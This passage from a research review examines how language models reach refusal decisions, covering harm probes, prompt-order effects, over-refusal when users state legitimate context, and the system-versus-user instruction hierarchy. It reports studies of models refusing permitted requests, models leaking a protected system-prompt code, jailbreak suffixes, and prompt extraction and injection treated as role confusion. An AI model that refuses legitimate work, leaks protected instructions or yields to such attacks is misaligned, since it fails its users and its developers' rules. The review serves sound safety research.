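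The hidden states did contain the missing distinction. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, their AUROC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. Text-only classifiers with the same training also reached 0.91 to 0.96, and adding the hidden states did not clearly improve them. A probe may therefore fail because of its training data, and even when it succeeds, it may be detecting only information that is available from the text.

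This matters for experiments on context, where a probe can ignore a rule that the model uses. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on cases paired with a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. When they deleted or replaced the rule, their probe's accuracy stayed the same. On cases with the stated outcome removed, the probe's AUROC was 0.26 higher than a word-count classifier's, so it contained more than vocabulary. But on average over eleven kinds of data, the two tied at 0.728. Sadhu and colleagues describe the detectors as rule-blind, but the monitored model may still use the rule. To find out, researchers have to change the rule and see whether the model's reply changes.

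Mishra and colleagues got their best results for probes when they set the thresholds only on harmless requests with alarming words, the kind of prompt behind many over-refusals. With 2,000 training examples per class, the probes caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did, while a sentence-embedding classifier with the same training gained only 3 points. The probes' results were also largely independent of each model's own decision, so the hidden states seem to contain a judgment of harm that neither the refusals nor the text classifier captured. However, at the same threshold, the linear probe at the end-of-instruction position flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, whereas the models refused 4%.

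### From readable to used

A probe that passes all these tests shows that a hidden state contains information about harm, but the model may not use that information there. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer tested (AUROC of at least 0.997). Yet removing the refusal direction at layer 8 affected refusal only about one-seventieth as much as removing it at layer 16.

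Layer 8 may still contribute to refusal, because a test of one layer can miss its contribution if later layers restore the missing signal. Perhaps for this reason, removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together did affect refusal. But that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect by itself, and removing directions from many layers at once doesn't show which one mattered.

Patching gives stronger evidence when it changes the outcome in both directions, because an added vector may produce refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. This is why Reblitz-Richardson both added and removed harm.

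The features that a probe relies on can also differ from those that affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked internal features by how much a probe relied on them and by how much they affected a model's choice between "True" and "False". Changing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's answers. Another group of features affected both.

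Choosing a layer because a probe works best there can lead researchers to study the wrong part of the network. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a model inferred how expert its conversation partner was. A probe could read this most easily at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the model's behaviour. Changes began to affect behaviour only near layer 36, and probes could read little in the layers where they did. This delay did not occur when the partner's expertise was stated outright. The study covers one model, a small set of synthetic conversations and a trait unrelated to safety, so the same gap may not occur for refusal.

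## Whether the model uses a caveat that comes after the request

Researchers can test whether a model uses a caveat by moving it and checking whether the reply changes. For example, the prompts "I'm debugging a Linux server. How do I kill this process?" and "How do I kill this process? I'm debugging a Linux server." contain the same words and ask for the same help. If a model reliably answers the first and refuses the second, only the caveat's position can explain the difference.

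### What the causal mask predicts

With the caveat last, the hidden states at "kill" and "process" are exactly what they would be without it. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, express this rule for a question Q and answer options O that come before a passage of text C:

I(h_O ; C | Q, O) = 0

Here h_O is the hidden states of the options, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Once the question and the options are known, these states add no information about the passage.

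Later tokens can still combine the caveat with the request, and Ok and Lee acknowledge that an ideal model could compensate for the order at the last token. A late caveat should therefore worsen the model's decision only slightly if the model assesses the request at the template tokens, but much more if it classifies the request at "kill" and later copies the result.

The mask also limits what a probe can show. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that a suffix can't affect the states of the request before it, so a probe on the request's own words must give the same reading whether or not a jailbreak suffix follows. An unchanged harm signal at those words therefore isn't evidence that the model recognised the harm despite the suffix. The end-of-instruction position is ambiguous too, because it comes after the suffix only if researchers count the suffix as part of the request.

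### A passage placed after the question

In the largest test of order, Ok and Lee gave 21 open models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice reading comprehension questions. The models answered 69.3% correctly on average when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after. They scored almost the same as that lower figure without the passage.

Ok and Lee considered two explanations besides the causal mask. The first was that the late order was unfamiliar from training, but five worked examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The second was that the models no longer retained the options by the end of the passage, but they could repeat them slightly more accurately in the late order than in the early one. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap. FalconMamba 7B, which isn't a transformer but processes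 text strictly from left to right as causally masked transformers do, had a gap of 18.5 points.

The researchers then changed what the options could draw on:

| Order and intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3% |
| Passage first, with the options blocked from attending to it | 42.5% |
| Passage last | 54.5% |
| Passage last, with option states patched in from the other order | 60.5% |
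| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 62.8% |

Both repairs helped, but the better one closed only a little over half of the gap. Blocking attention reduced performance by 12 points more than moving the passage to the end, although the options' tokens get no information from the passage in either case. When the passage comes last, its tokens can still attend to the options, whereas blocking prevents attention in both directions. The extra loss may come from removing that remaining attention, or from running the models in a way they weren't trained for.

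Asking the models to reason step by step cut the gap between the orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points. Accuracy was lower for both orders than in the main test, at 58.1% and 50.6%, but Ok and Lee scored the two tests differently, so only the gaps are comparable. It therefore isn't clear that reasoning helped with the late order. In Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, the gap was 11.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.0 points with it.

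Placement may matter less for a one-sentence caveat than it did for these passages. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones, though the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. A reading question also requires the model to compare each option with the evidence, while a caveat such as "on Linux" only has to change the meaning of one word.

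### Repeating the prompt

If late context lowers accuracy because earlier tokens can't draw on it, writing the prompt twice should help, since every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven commercial and open models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and made none significantly worse. Chance alone would have produced about seven significant results at the paper's threshold, counting both improvements and declines.

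Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the extra length can't explain the gains. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, as expected given the mask. In one task built to show the effect, the models had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question after the list. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%.

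When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. They expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy.

A full second copy is expensive for long prompts. It doubles the stored states and roughly quadruples the work of attention. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, therefore repeat only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. They rank each token t by

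NLL(t) = −log P(t | all earlier tokens)

which is large when the model gave the token a low probability. A small added network estimates from an early layer which tokens rank highest, and the method appends about 15% of the prompt's tokens after a short instruction to pay attention to them. Over seven tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with selective repetition. Across the models they tested, the selective method needed 59.4% of the storage and 79.0% of the prompt-processing computation of full repetition.

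The average gain is small, and full repetition lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on one general-knowledge test from 62.5% to 60.3%. Neither study measured refusals, which repetition could make more or less likely. Repeating "How do I kill this process? I'm debugging a Linux server." creates a second "kill" whose state can include the caveat. But it also makes an alarming word appear twice, and selective repetition might repeat that word without the caveat.

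The looser mask that Katz and colleagues trained models to use needs no second copy. It lets token i draw on token j if

j ≤ i or S(i) = S(j)

where S gives the number of the block, such as the system prompt or the user's message. "Kill" could then draw on a caveat later in the same message, but not on one in a later turn. The gains were uneven, since results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a story continues, improved in only three of the seven models.

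Researchers would have to train an existing chat model with this mask before testing whether its mistaken refusals disappear, and the training could itself change when the model refuses. When Katz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with the ordinary mask and then switched to the looser one without retraining, its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fell to zero.

### Text that has more influence at the end

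In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026), some text had its greatest effect when it came last, so the results above may not mean that a model gives too little weight to whatever comes last. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always answered correctly, and added a paragraph recommending a wrong answer. Ni kept the wording the same and put the paragraph at the end of the system prompt, just before the question, or after the answer options.

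A bare claim that a certain option was correct caused the most errors when it came after the options. The error rate was 21.7% in that position and 10.9% with the claim in the system prompt, compared with about 1% without the claim. The pattern reversed when the claim came with a persuasive false argument. The error rate was then 67.2% when they came before the question and 40.4% when they came after the options. Both patterns reappeared when Ni used an independently written version of the prompt. Moving the paragraph from the system prompt to the top of the user's message changed the error rate by only a few points.

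The causal mask is a plausible explanation, though Ni did not examine the model's internals. An argument that comes first can change how the model represents the question and each option. A claim that only names an option doesn't need to change those representations and may have more effect close to the answer. If refusals work the same way, "I'm debugging a Linux server" should help more before the request, because it changes what "kill" means, whereas a plain assurance that the request is harmless might have more effect after it.

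Position may hardly matter in short prompts with simple content. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had eleven model configurations rate the importance of ten workplace messages. Putting the important messages last raised accuracy by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with putting them first. This difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level by itself (p = 0.033), but not after a standard correction for the five planned comparisons (p = 0.098).

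### Harmless explanations of alarming requests

Few safety experiments hold the wording of a caveat fixed and change only its position. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) observes that most over-refusal benchmarks evaluate each prompt independently. Researchers have more often tested whether adding an explanation reduces refusals, and in several cases it increased them.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting a sentence such as "I am a defense lawyer" before harmless requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The tests used four open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. In three of them, refusals rose significantly, and claiming to work for a supreme court generally had a larger effect than claiming to be a lawyer. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of 1,000 requests without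 the sentence and changed little with it.

The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from real judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Adding the supreme-court sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the English versions from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none of these texts with or without the sentence. Llama clearly failed to use the context properly, but the context can't have arrived too late, because it came before the request and every token of the request could draw on it.

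The study did not include an unrelated sentence as a control, so some of the effect could come from adding any text before the request. In Ni's experiment, attaching unrelated everyday sentences to the bare claim lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. Still, Llama's refusals rose by 50 points, a much larger change, and the stronger claim of authority usually had the larger effect.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission or a defensive role and 11.6% of the others. Among prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned permission or a defensive role and 28.7% of those that didn't. These figures count vague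 or evasive answers as refusals.

Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when the task sounded dangerous, which would produce a difference in refusal rates even if the mention had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded refused prompts to remove the mention, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from sampling a second reply to prompts that a model had already refused. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks, which often contain false claims of this kind. If so, models use the claim but treat it as a reason to refuse.

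A specific explanation can work better than a claim of authority. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 24 requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, such as getting into a locked phone. The model refused 62% of them when the user gave no purpose, 33% when the stated purpose was harmless (it was their own phone) and 71% when it was harmful. This very small model therefore used the explanation to some extent. However, stating a harmful purpose raised the number of refusals only from 15 to 17, and the test did not compare different positions for the explanation.

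The model's representation of the user affects refusal even when the prompt doesn't change. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) steered a model's hidden states from representing a hostile user towards a well-meaning one, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. A user's explanation could affect refusal by changing this representation, but the experiment does not show how much a sentence from the user would change it, or whether the sentence would have to come before the request.

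Direct evidence also shows that text after the request can affect a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) ranks words by how strongly they affect refusals in small open models. Appending a word from the reassuring end of the ranking to harmful prompts made refusals modestly less common. Because of the mask, the appended word must have acted through later tokens. But a single word doesn't explain the request, and this result may reflect sensitivity to wording more than an understanding of what the user wants.

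### Harmful content that comes last

If models settled on compliance early in a prompt, they should often miss harmful content at the end. Studies disagree about whether they do. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models asked to find harmful sentences did so most reliably near the beginning of the prompt and least reliably at the end. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) placed harmful text in material that the user wanted the model to work with. Most models produced harmful replies most often when that text was in the middle, and such replies were relatively hard to elicit when it was at the end.

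*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split a harmful aim into fragments that the model had to combine, and placed them in four regions of a long text. Their position made little difference to how often the models responded safely. This task differs from the detection task, since a model can fail to list a harmful sentence and still refuse to act on it. But if models committed to a decision early, harmful content at the end should have succeeded consistently more often, and only the detection task shows a weakness there.

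*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the two orders relevant here, placing a risky instruction either before or after a document that averaged about 5,400 words. It counted a case as safe only if the model responded safely in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate fell from 74.2% with the instruction alone to 13.4% with the document, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 89.9% to 77.7%.

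The joint rate doesn't show which order is worse. It also exaggerates the document's effect, because a model has two chances to fail with the document and only one without it. If Llama's failures in the two orders were independent and equally common, a joint rate of 13.4% would mean it responded safely about 37% of the time in each order (0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.134), which would still be half its rate without the document.

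### Explanations in a later turn

When a model refuses and the user then explains what the request was for, the context does arrive after a decision. The new reply starts from new template tokens, which can attend to the request, the refusal and the explanation. The attention mask therefore allows the model to reconsider, but with its earlier refusal now in the context.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a checklist-based benchmark to measure whether a model becomes helpful once the user has clarified that their intent is harmless. It cites earlier studies in which models often failed to use the context of a statement even when the prompt supplied it.

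Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested longer conversations using 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a magical world, each with 20 requests that were safe within it. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the requests over the first five turns, but 56% over all twenty. Qwen2-VL fell from just under 40% to 27%. The researchers attribute the decline to replies that drifted further from the scenario and then became context for later replies.

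A simpler possible reason is that the model received the scenario only with the first request. From the second turn onwards, its prompt contained only the latest request and up to four of its own earlier replies, so it had to infer the scenario from those replies. A refusal at turn 15 therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the scenario, which was no longer in its prompt. Removing the earlier replies as well generally lowered compliance further, which suggests that the models used the indirect context in those replies.

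Tools can also supply new context during a task. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to a tool still represent much of the information about whether a request is harmful but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of this change appears as soon as the prompt lists the tool, before any instruction to use it. The change comes from context that is present before the reply begins. The experiment doesn't test whether a model revises a refusal after a tool returns new information.

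An earlier refusal doesn't necessarily make the next one more likely. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' replies to the same request at the start of a conversation and after they had refused a larger one. After the refusal, compliance rose by 20.5 percentage points for requests for a simple verdict but fell by 11.7 points for requests for material someone could use. These results relied on only one reply per case. A separate test on 39 verdict requests found a smaller rise of 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 17.7. The type of request mattered much more than the earlier refusal. When 265 refused requests were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently complied with 263.

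Ni's study gives the clearest measure of how a model's earlier answer affects its response to a correction, although it concerns factual questions. Ni took questions that Qwen3.5-27B had first answered wrongly and added a note giving the correct answer. With the note, the model's final answer was correct in 80.2% of cases when the prompt left out its first answer, but in only 23.3% when the prompt included its earlier reasoning and answer.

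Part of this difference would have occurred without the note, because the model corrected itself in 21.4% of cases when it answered again without seeing its earlier answer and in 8.5% when that answer was in the prompt. After allowing for this, the earlier answer still reduced the note's effect by about 40 percentage points. A note that also explained why its answer was correct worked much better, and the model then answered correctly in 71.4% of cases even with its earlier answer in the prompt.

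This can happen even if the model does not regard the earlier answer as its own. In the reverse test, where a wrong note followed a correct answer, the answer reduced the note's effect about equally whether the prompt attributed it to the model or to another participant. If refusals behave the same way, a user who receives a mistaken refusal would do better to explain the purpose of the request than just insist that it is harmless. Putting the explanation and the request together in a new conversation might work even better, since the prompt would no longer contain the earlier refusal.

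## How system and user instructions are weighed against each other

The system prompt usually comes before the user's request, so a chat model computes the system prompt's states without access to the request. People often picture the model instead as reading the request first and then checking it against the developer's rules.

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant has the rule "If the user asks about doses for children, refer them to a pharmacist." The model's hidden states at the tokens of that sentence are the same whether the user then asks about a child's dose or about opening hours, so they can represent the rule but not whether it applies. The model has to compute that at the tokens of the request or later.

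*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, describes the system prompt as the standing instructions that set an assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behaviour. The identity affects every reply, but refusal rules are usually conditional and should affect only some.

This difference complicates a finding by Usama and Chang in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026). They measured how much different system prompts changed the hidden states of 17 models. They counted a layer as changed when its similarity to the same layer without a system prompt fell below 0.95, where 1 means the same structure. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50.3% of the layers on average, safety prompts changed 7.3%, and near-empty prompts changed 4.9%. Yet a probe could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, with a mean accuracy of 97.8%.

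Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, but their 100 test queries were general questions about facts, reasoning and writing. A rule against harmful help doesn't apply to such queries, so even a model that followed the rule perfectly would show little change. A prompt that removed all restrictions changed much the same layers as the safety prompts, which is also unsurprising if none of the queries called for a restriction. The experiment would need harmful requests to show whether safety prompts have only shallow effects.

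### The instruction hierarchy in practice

When the developer and the user give conflicting instructions, the developer's are supposed to win. The instruction hierarchy is the ranking that settles such conflicts. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, write it as

system ≻ user ≻ conversation history ≻ tool output

Under an instruction hierarchy, an instruction applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues made following this hierarchy a training goal in 2024. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on artificial conflicts, which made it better at obeying the higher-ranked instruction. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, gave developers precedence over users in 2024.

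Models often failed to follow this ranking even on trivial matters. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on conflicts that a program could score, such as a system prompt that demanded at least ten sentences and a user who wanted fewer than five. The study combined 100 tasks with six kinds of conflict and tested each conflict in both directions. The models satisfied a constraint given alone 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, but when two conflicted, they followed the system prompt's constraint and not the user's 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system's constraint raised its rate on simple prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, the best result in the study.

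Models did not always resolve the conflict correctly, even when they mentioned it. The larger of two Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, mentioned the contradiction in 20.3% of its replies, but followed the system prompt in only 30.7% of those. The models also strongly favored certain constraints, whether they came from the system prompt or the user.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, include newer ones and report their scores on the conflicts in IHEval, a benchmark for the hierarchy:

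| Model | Without written reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and a reminder that the system prompt takes precedence | After further training on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Qwen3.6 scored 87.9% without reasoning when the instructions did not conflict. Newer models can therefore follow the hierarchy much more reliably, but at least in Qwen3.6, the improvement depends heavily on reasoning and an explicit reminder.

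### Which side wins, and whether a probe can tell

A low rate of obedience to the system prompt doesn't show that a model ignores who gave an instruction. It may simply prefer the user's constraint, or whichever instruction comes last. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. In the conflict condition, the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message the other. In the control condition, the user's message contained both. The effect of the system role is then

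D = share of replies that follow the system instruction − share that follow the same instruction when it comes first in the user's message

If a model follows an instruction 40% of the time when the user gives it first, but 10% of the time when it is in the system prompt, D is −0.30, which means that putting the instruction in the system prompt made the model less likely to follow it.

| Effect of the system role | Models and their values of D |
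|---|---|
| Strengthens the instruction | Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19) |
| Makes little difference | Gemma 3 27B (+0.02), Gemma 4 E2B (−0.03) |
| Weakens the instruction | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama 3.3 70B (−0.26), Llama 3.1 8B (−0.29) |

Gemma 3's chat template has no separate system role and puts the developer's text into the user's turn, which probably explains its result. All eight models followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so the differences come from how they handle conflicting instructions.

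Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts with user instructions. To test whether the model's hidden states indicated which instruction it would follow, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on them at the last token of the prompt. The best probe, at layer 26 of 32, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5.

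A classifier that used only metadata (which instructions conflicted, which side gave each one and how each side phrased its demand) reached 0.80. The model almost always favours certain constraints, so the winner can often be predicted from the constraints alone. The difference between 0.80 and 0.97 is better evidence that the states contain something about the outcome of a particular conflict, but the size of that difference depends on the kind of probe. A difference-in-means probe reached only 0.81.

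The researchers report similar peak accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B (0.95) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93), but those peaks came from probes on tokens of the reply. By then the model had begun writing, so the probes could partly be detecting the format or language it had already chosen. Only the Llama result shows such high accuracy before the reply.

The researchers used steering to test whether these states affect the outcome. They trained a probe at layer 12 on each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding the average to Llama's hidden states raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530. As with harm probes, the direction that best separated the outcomes at that layer was a poor one for changing behaviour. Adding it raised the share to only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

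The increase to 0.530 was uneven. Each conflict was tested in both directions, and of the eight resulting cases, six ended above 0.65 and two stayed near zero. Some replies were also wrongly counted as successes, because the program that checked for the present tense only checked that the past tense was absent. It accepted one reply that steering had pushed into the future tense. The result still shows that a change at layer 12 can often reverse which instruction the model follows, but only for choices of format and style.

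### The stage at which the system prompt loses

Zeng also probed Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both the system and user instructions in full. The outcome of a conflict between them became readable in the early layers. The probe's score rose steeply through the lower layers and levelled off near layer 10.

Zeng did not include a metadata baseline, and the type of constraint predicts much of the outcome, so the model may have identified the constraints by layer 10 without yet having chosen between them. The probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues peaked at layers 14, 20 and 26, depending on the method, which is also consistent with the choice forming later.

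To measure how the two instructions compete, Zeng added up how much attention to each instruction's tokens directly raised or lowered the score of the first reply token. The instructions had opposite effects in 25.6% of system-user conflicts, and the system prompt's instruction raised the score in only 10.9% of those. For comparison, Zeng put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one of them to a majority of professionals. The instructions then had opposite effects in 16.4% of cases, but the majority's instruction raised the score in 71.7% of those.

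These figures cover only the direct effect of attention on one token, and the first word of a reply is weak evidence of how long the reply will be. In Zeng's steering experiment, a vector taken from the difference between consensus and system-user conflicts shortened the answer to a question, both when the system asked for brevity and when the user did. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, but a vector that simply shortens answers would produce the same result.

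Kariyappa and Suh located failures by reading the models' written reasoning. They divided the task into three stages and assigned each failure to the first stage that went wrong.

| Stage | What a failure looks like | Where such failures were most common |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the instructions | The reasoning omits or misstates the system's rule | Formatting conflicts in longer conversations, for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
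| Resolving the conflict | The reasoning mentions both instructions but gives the wrong one priority | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on safety conflicts and on formatting conflicts in short conversations |
| Carrying out the result | The reasoning reaches the right decision but the reply breaks the rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6, on safety conflicts |

The conversations differed only in the number of harmless exchanges (zero, four or eight) between the system prompt and the conflicting request. With more exchanges, the models broke the rules more often, and more of their formatting failures came from losing track of the system instruction.

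In one failure of the third kind, the system prompt contained a secret code and a rule against revealing it. The user asked for the instructions in another form. The model's reasoning included the correct judgment that the reply must not contain the code, but the model then translated the whole system prompt, including the code.

This division is based on another model's reading of the reasoning text, which may not reflect the computation that produced the reply. For example, the hidden states may still contain a rule that the text omits. Even so, no single stage accounts for the failures, which vary with the model, the kind of rule and the length of the conversation.

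### Privilege for the start of the text

A model that follows the system prompt because of its role should obey a rule wherever it appears in that prompt. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to treat the system prompt as instructions and the user's message as material to work on. The training used only harmless examples, so the models could not succeed by memorising what attacks look like. Llama's success rate against one set of attempts to extract the system prompt rose from 10% to 90%.

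Further tests showed that the model had instead learned to use the type of task to decide which text to obey. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training reduced this problem and raised the model's success rate against hijacking attempts from 33% to 72%.

The model still relied on a second shortcut, giving special weight to tokens near the start of the text whether or not they contained the rule that mattered. In a simple password test, putting a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main rule cut the model's success from 100% to below 50%. In the researchers' main comparison, the same kind of sentences did much less damage after the rule. The researchers then changed only the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the text,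 so that the rule appeared to come later. The model again gradually stopped treating the rule as an instruction.

Every later token can still draw on the rule after this shift, so the shift changes how much authority the rule has over the model's response. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to strengthen the boundary between the roles by adding a gap in the position IDs between the system prompt and the user's message, and they report substantial improvements.

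The shortcut could be a product of their small training set, but a released model shows something similar. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on gpt-oss-20b to recognise which role's markers surrounded a passage. They used the same passages at the same positions for every role, so the probes could not use position to tell the roles apart. They then removed the markers from real conversations and shuffled the turns. The probes gave the earliest tokens a probability close to 100% of being system text, and this probability fell steadily as the text went on. When a real system prompt, with its proper markers, was placed 100 tokens into the text, the probes gave it a probability of about 5%.

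In 160 conflicts, the balance between the system and user scores had an AUROC of 0.74 for predicting whether the model would follow the user's instruction, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone. The probe results can't be the whole explanation, because the system role did strengthen an instruction in three models, including gpt-oss-20b. That model's markers must have some effect on behaviour that these probes don't detect.

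In other experiments, the role by itself made little or no consistent difference. In Ni's tests, moving misleading advice out of the system prompt had little effect, but attributing it to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by at least 10 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with up to 160 compatible writing rules at once. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

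### A greater willingness to refuse

Developers also use system prompts to make models safer. This could work by helping a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it refuse more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

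d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

The researchers gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Changing the priority from answering to refusing lowered c from 0.553 to 0.302, and c fell in every model. The effect on d′ was much smaller and less consistent. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

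More explicit wording had a similar effect. As the prompts went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a default for uncertain cases, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ did not differ significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

The study measures refusals, which don't always show whether a model recognised a request as harmful. A model that answers a harmful request with a safe alternative counts as not refusing, which can lower d′ even if its judgment was sound. The study also tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each. But the evidence for the ten open models is extensive, and it suggests that a safety instruction mostly makes models more likely to refuse requests in general. That is a poor way to apply a conditional rule, which should change responses only to the requests it covers.

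### Whether timing explains the failures

Timing could explain these failures only if the model selected the user's instruction before it could factor in the system instruction's higher priority. The order of the text makes this unlikely, but it could still happen across layers, if the model selected an instruction in one layer and detected the conflict only in later layers.

Kariyappa and Suh tested whether models can recognise the conflict. They gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt with a rule to respond only in English, followed by harmless exchanges and a request to rewrite the last reply in French. The model obeyed the system prompt in 61.7% of cases after one exchange and in none after eight. Yet when they asked it whether the latest request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it almost always answered correctly. The rule was therefore still accessible when the model broke it.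 A delay is still possible, because a direct question prompts a comparison that the model may not make in time, or at all, when it is just answering the user.

A second experiment comes closer to ruling out the explanation that the model recognizes the conflict too late to act on it. The researchers used a copy of the model only to detect conflicts between system and user instructions. When it found one, they inserted a warning after the user's message and restarted the reply, so that information about the conflict was available from the first layer. This greatly reduced failures on formatting rules. But when an attacker could keep adjusting the request, some attacks still succeeded, and the copy had detected the conflict in almost all of them. In those cases, the model followed the user even though the warning came before the reply began.

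The scores for Qwen3.6 are partly consistent with both explanations. Written reasoning raised its obedience from 42.9% to 71.1%, as expected if the model needed more computation to compare the instructions. However, even with reasoning, the reminder that the system prompt takes precedence added another 20 points, because it supplied a priority that the model had failed to apply by itself.

Most of this evidence suggests that models weigh the instructions wrongly, not that they process information about rank too late. Models often have both instructions available and can identify the conflict, but give too little weight to the system role and too much to the user's wording, the type of constraint or the position of the text. Others fail to retrieve a distant rule. Researchers could test whether delay plays any part by taking two prompts that differ only in which instruction has the system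 role. They would swap the hidden states of the role markers and instructions between the prompts, one layer at a time, and find the layer after which the swap no longer changes which instruction the model follows. If information about rank reached the end of the prompt only after that layer, the model would have chosen without it.

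## What changes inside the model when a framing turns refusal into compliance

A framing is text placed around a request, such as a persona for the model to adopt or a fictional scenario. When a model refuses the plain request but answers the framed one, the three views predict different patterns in its hidden states.

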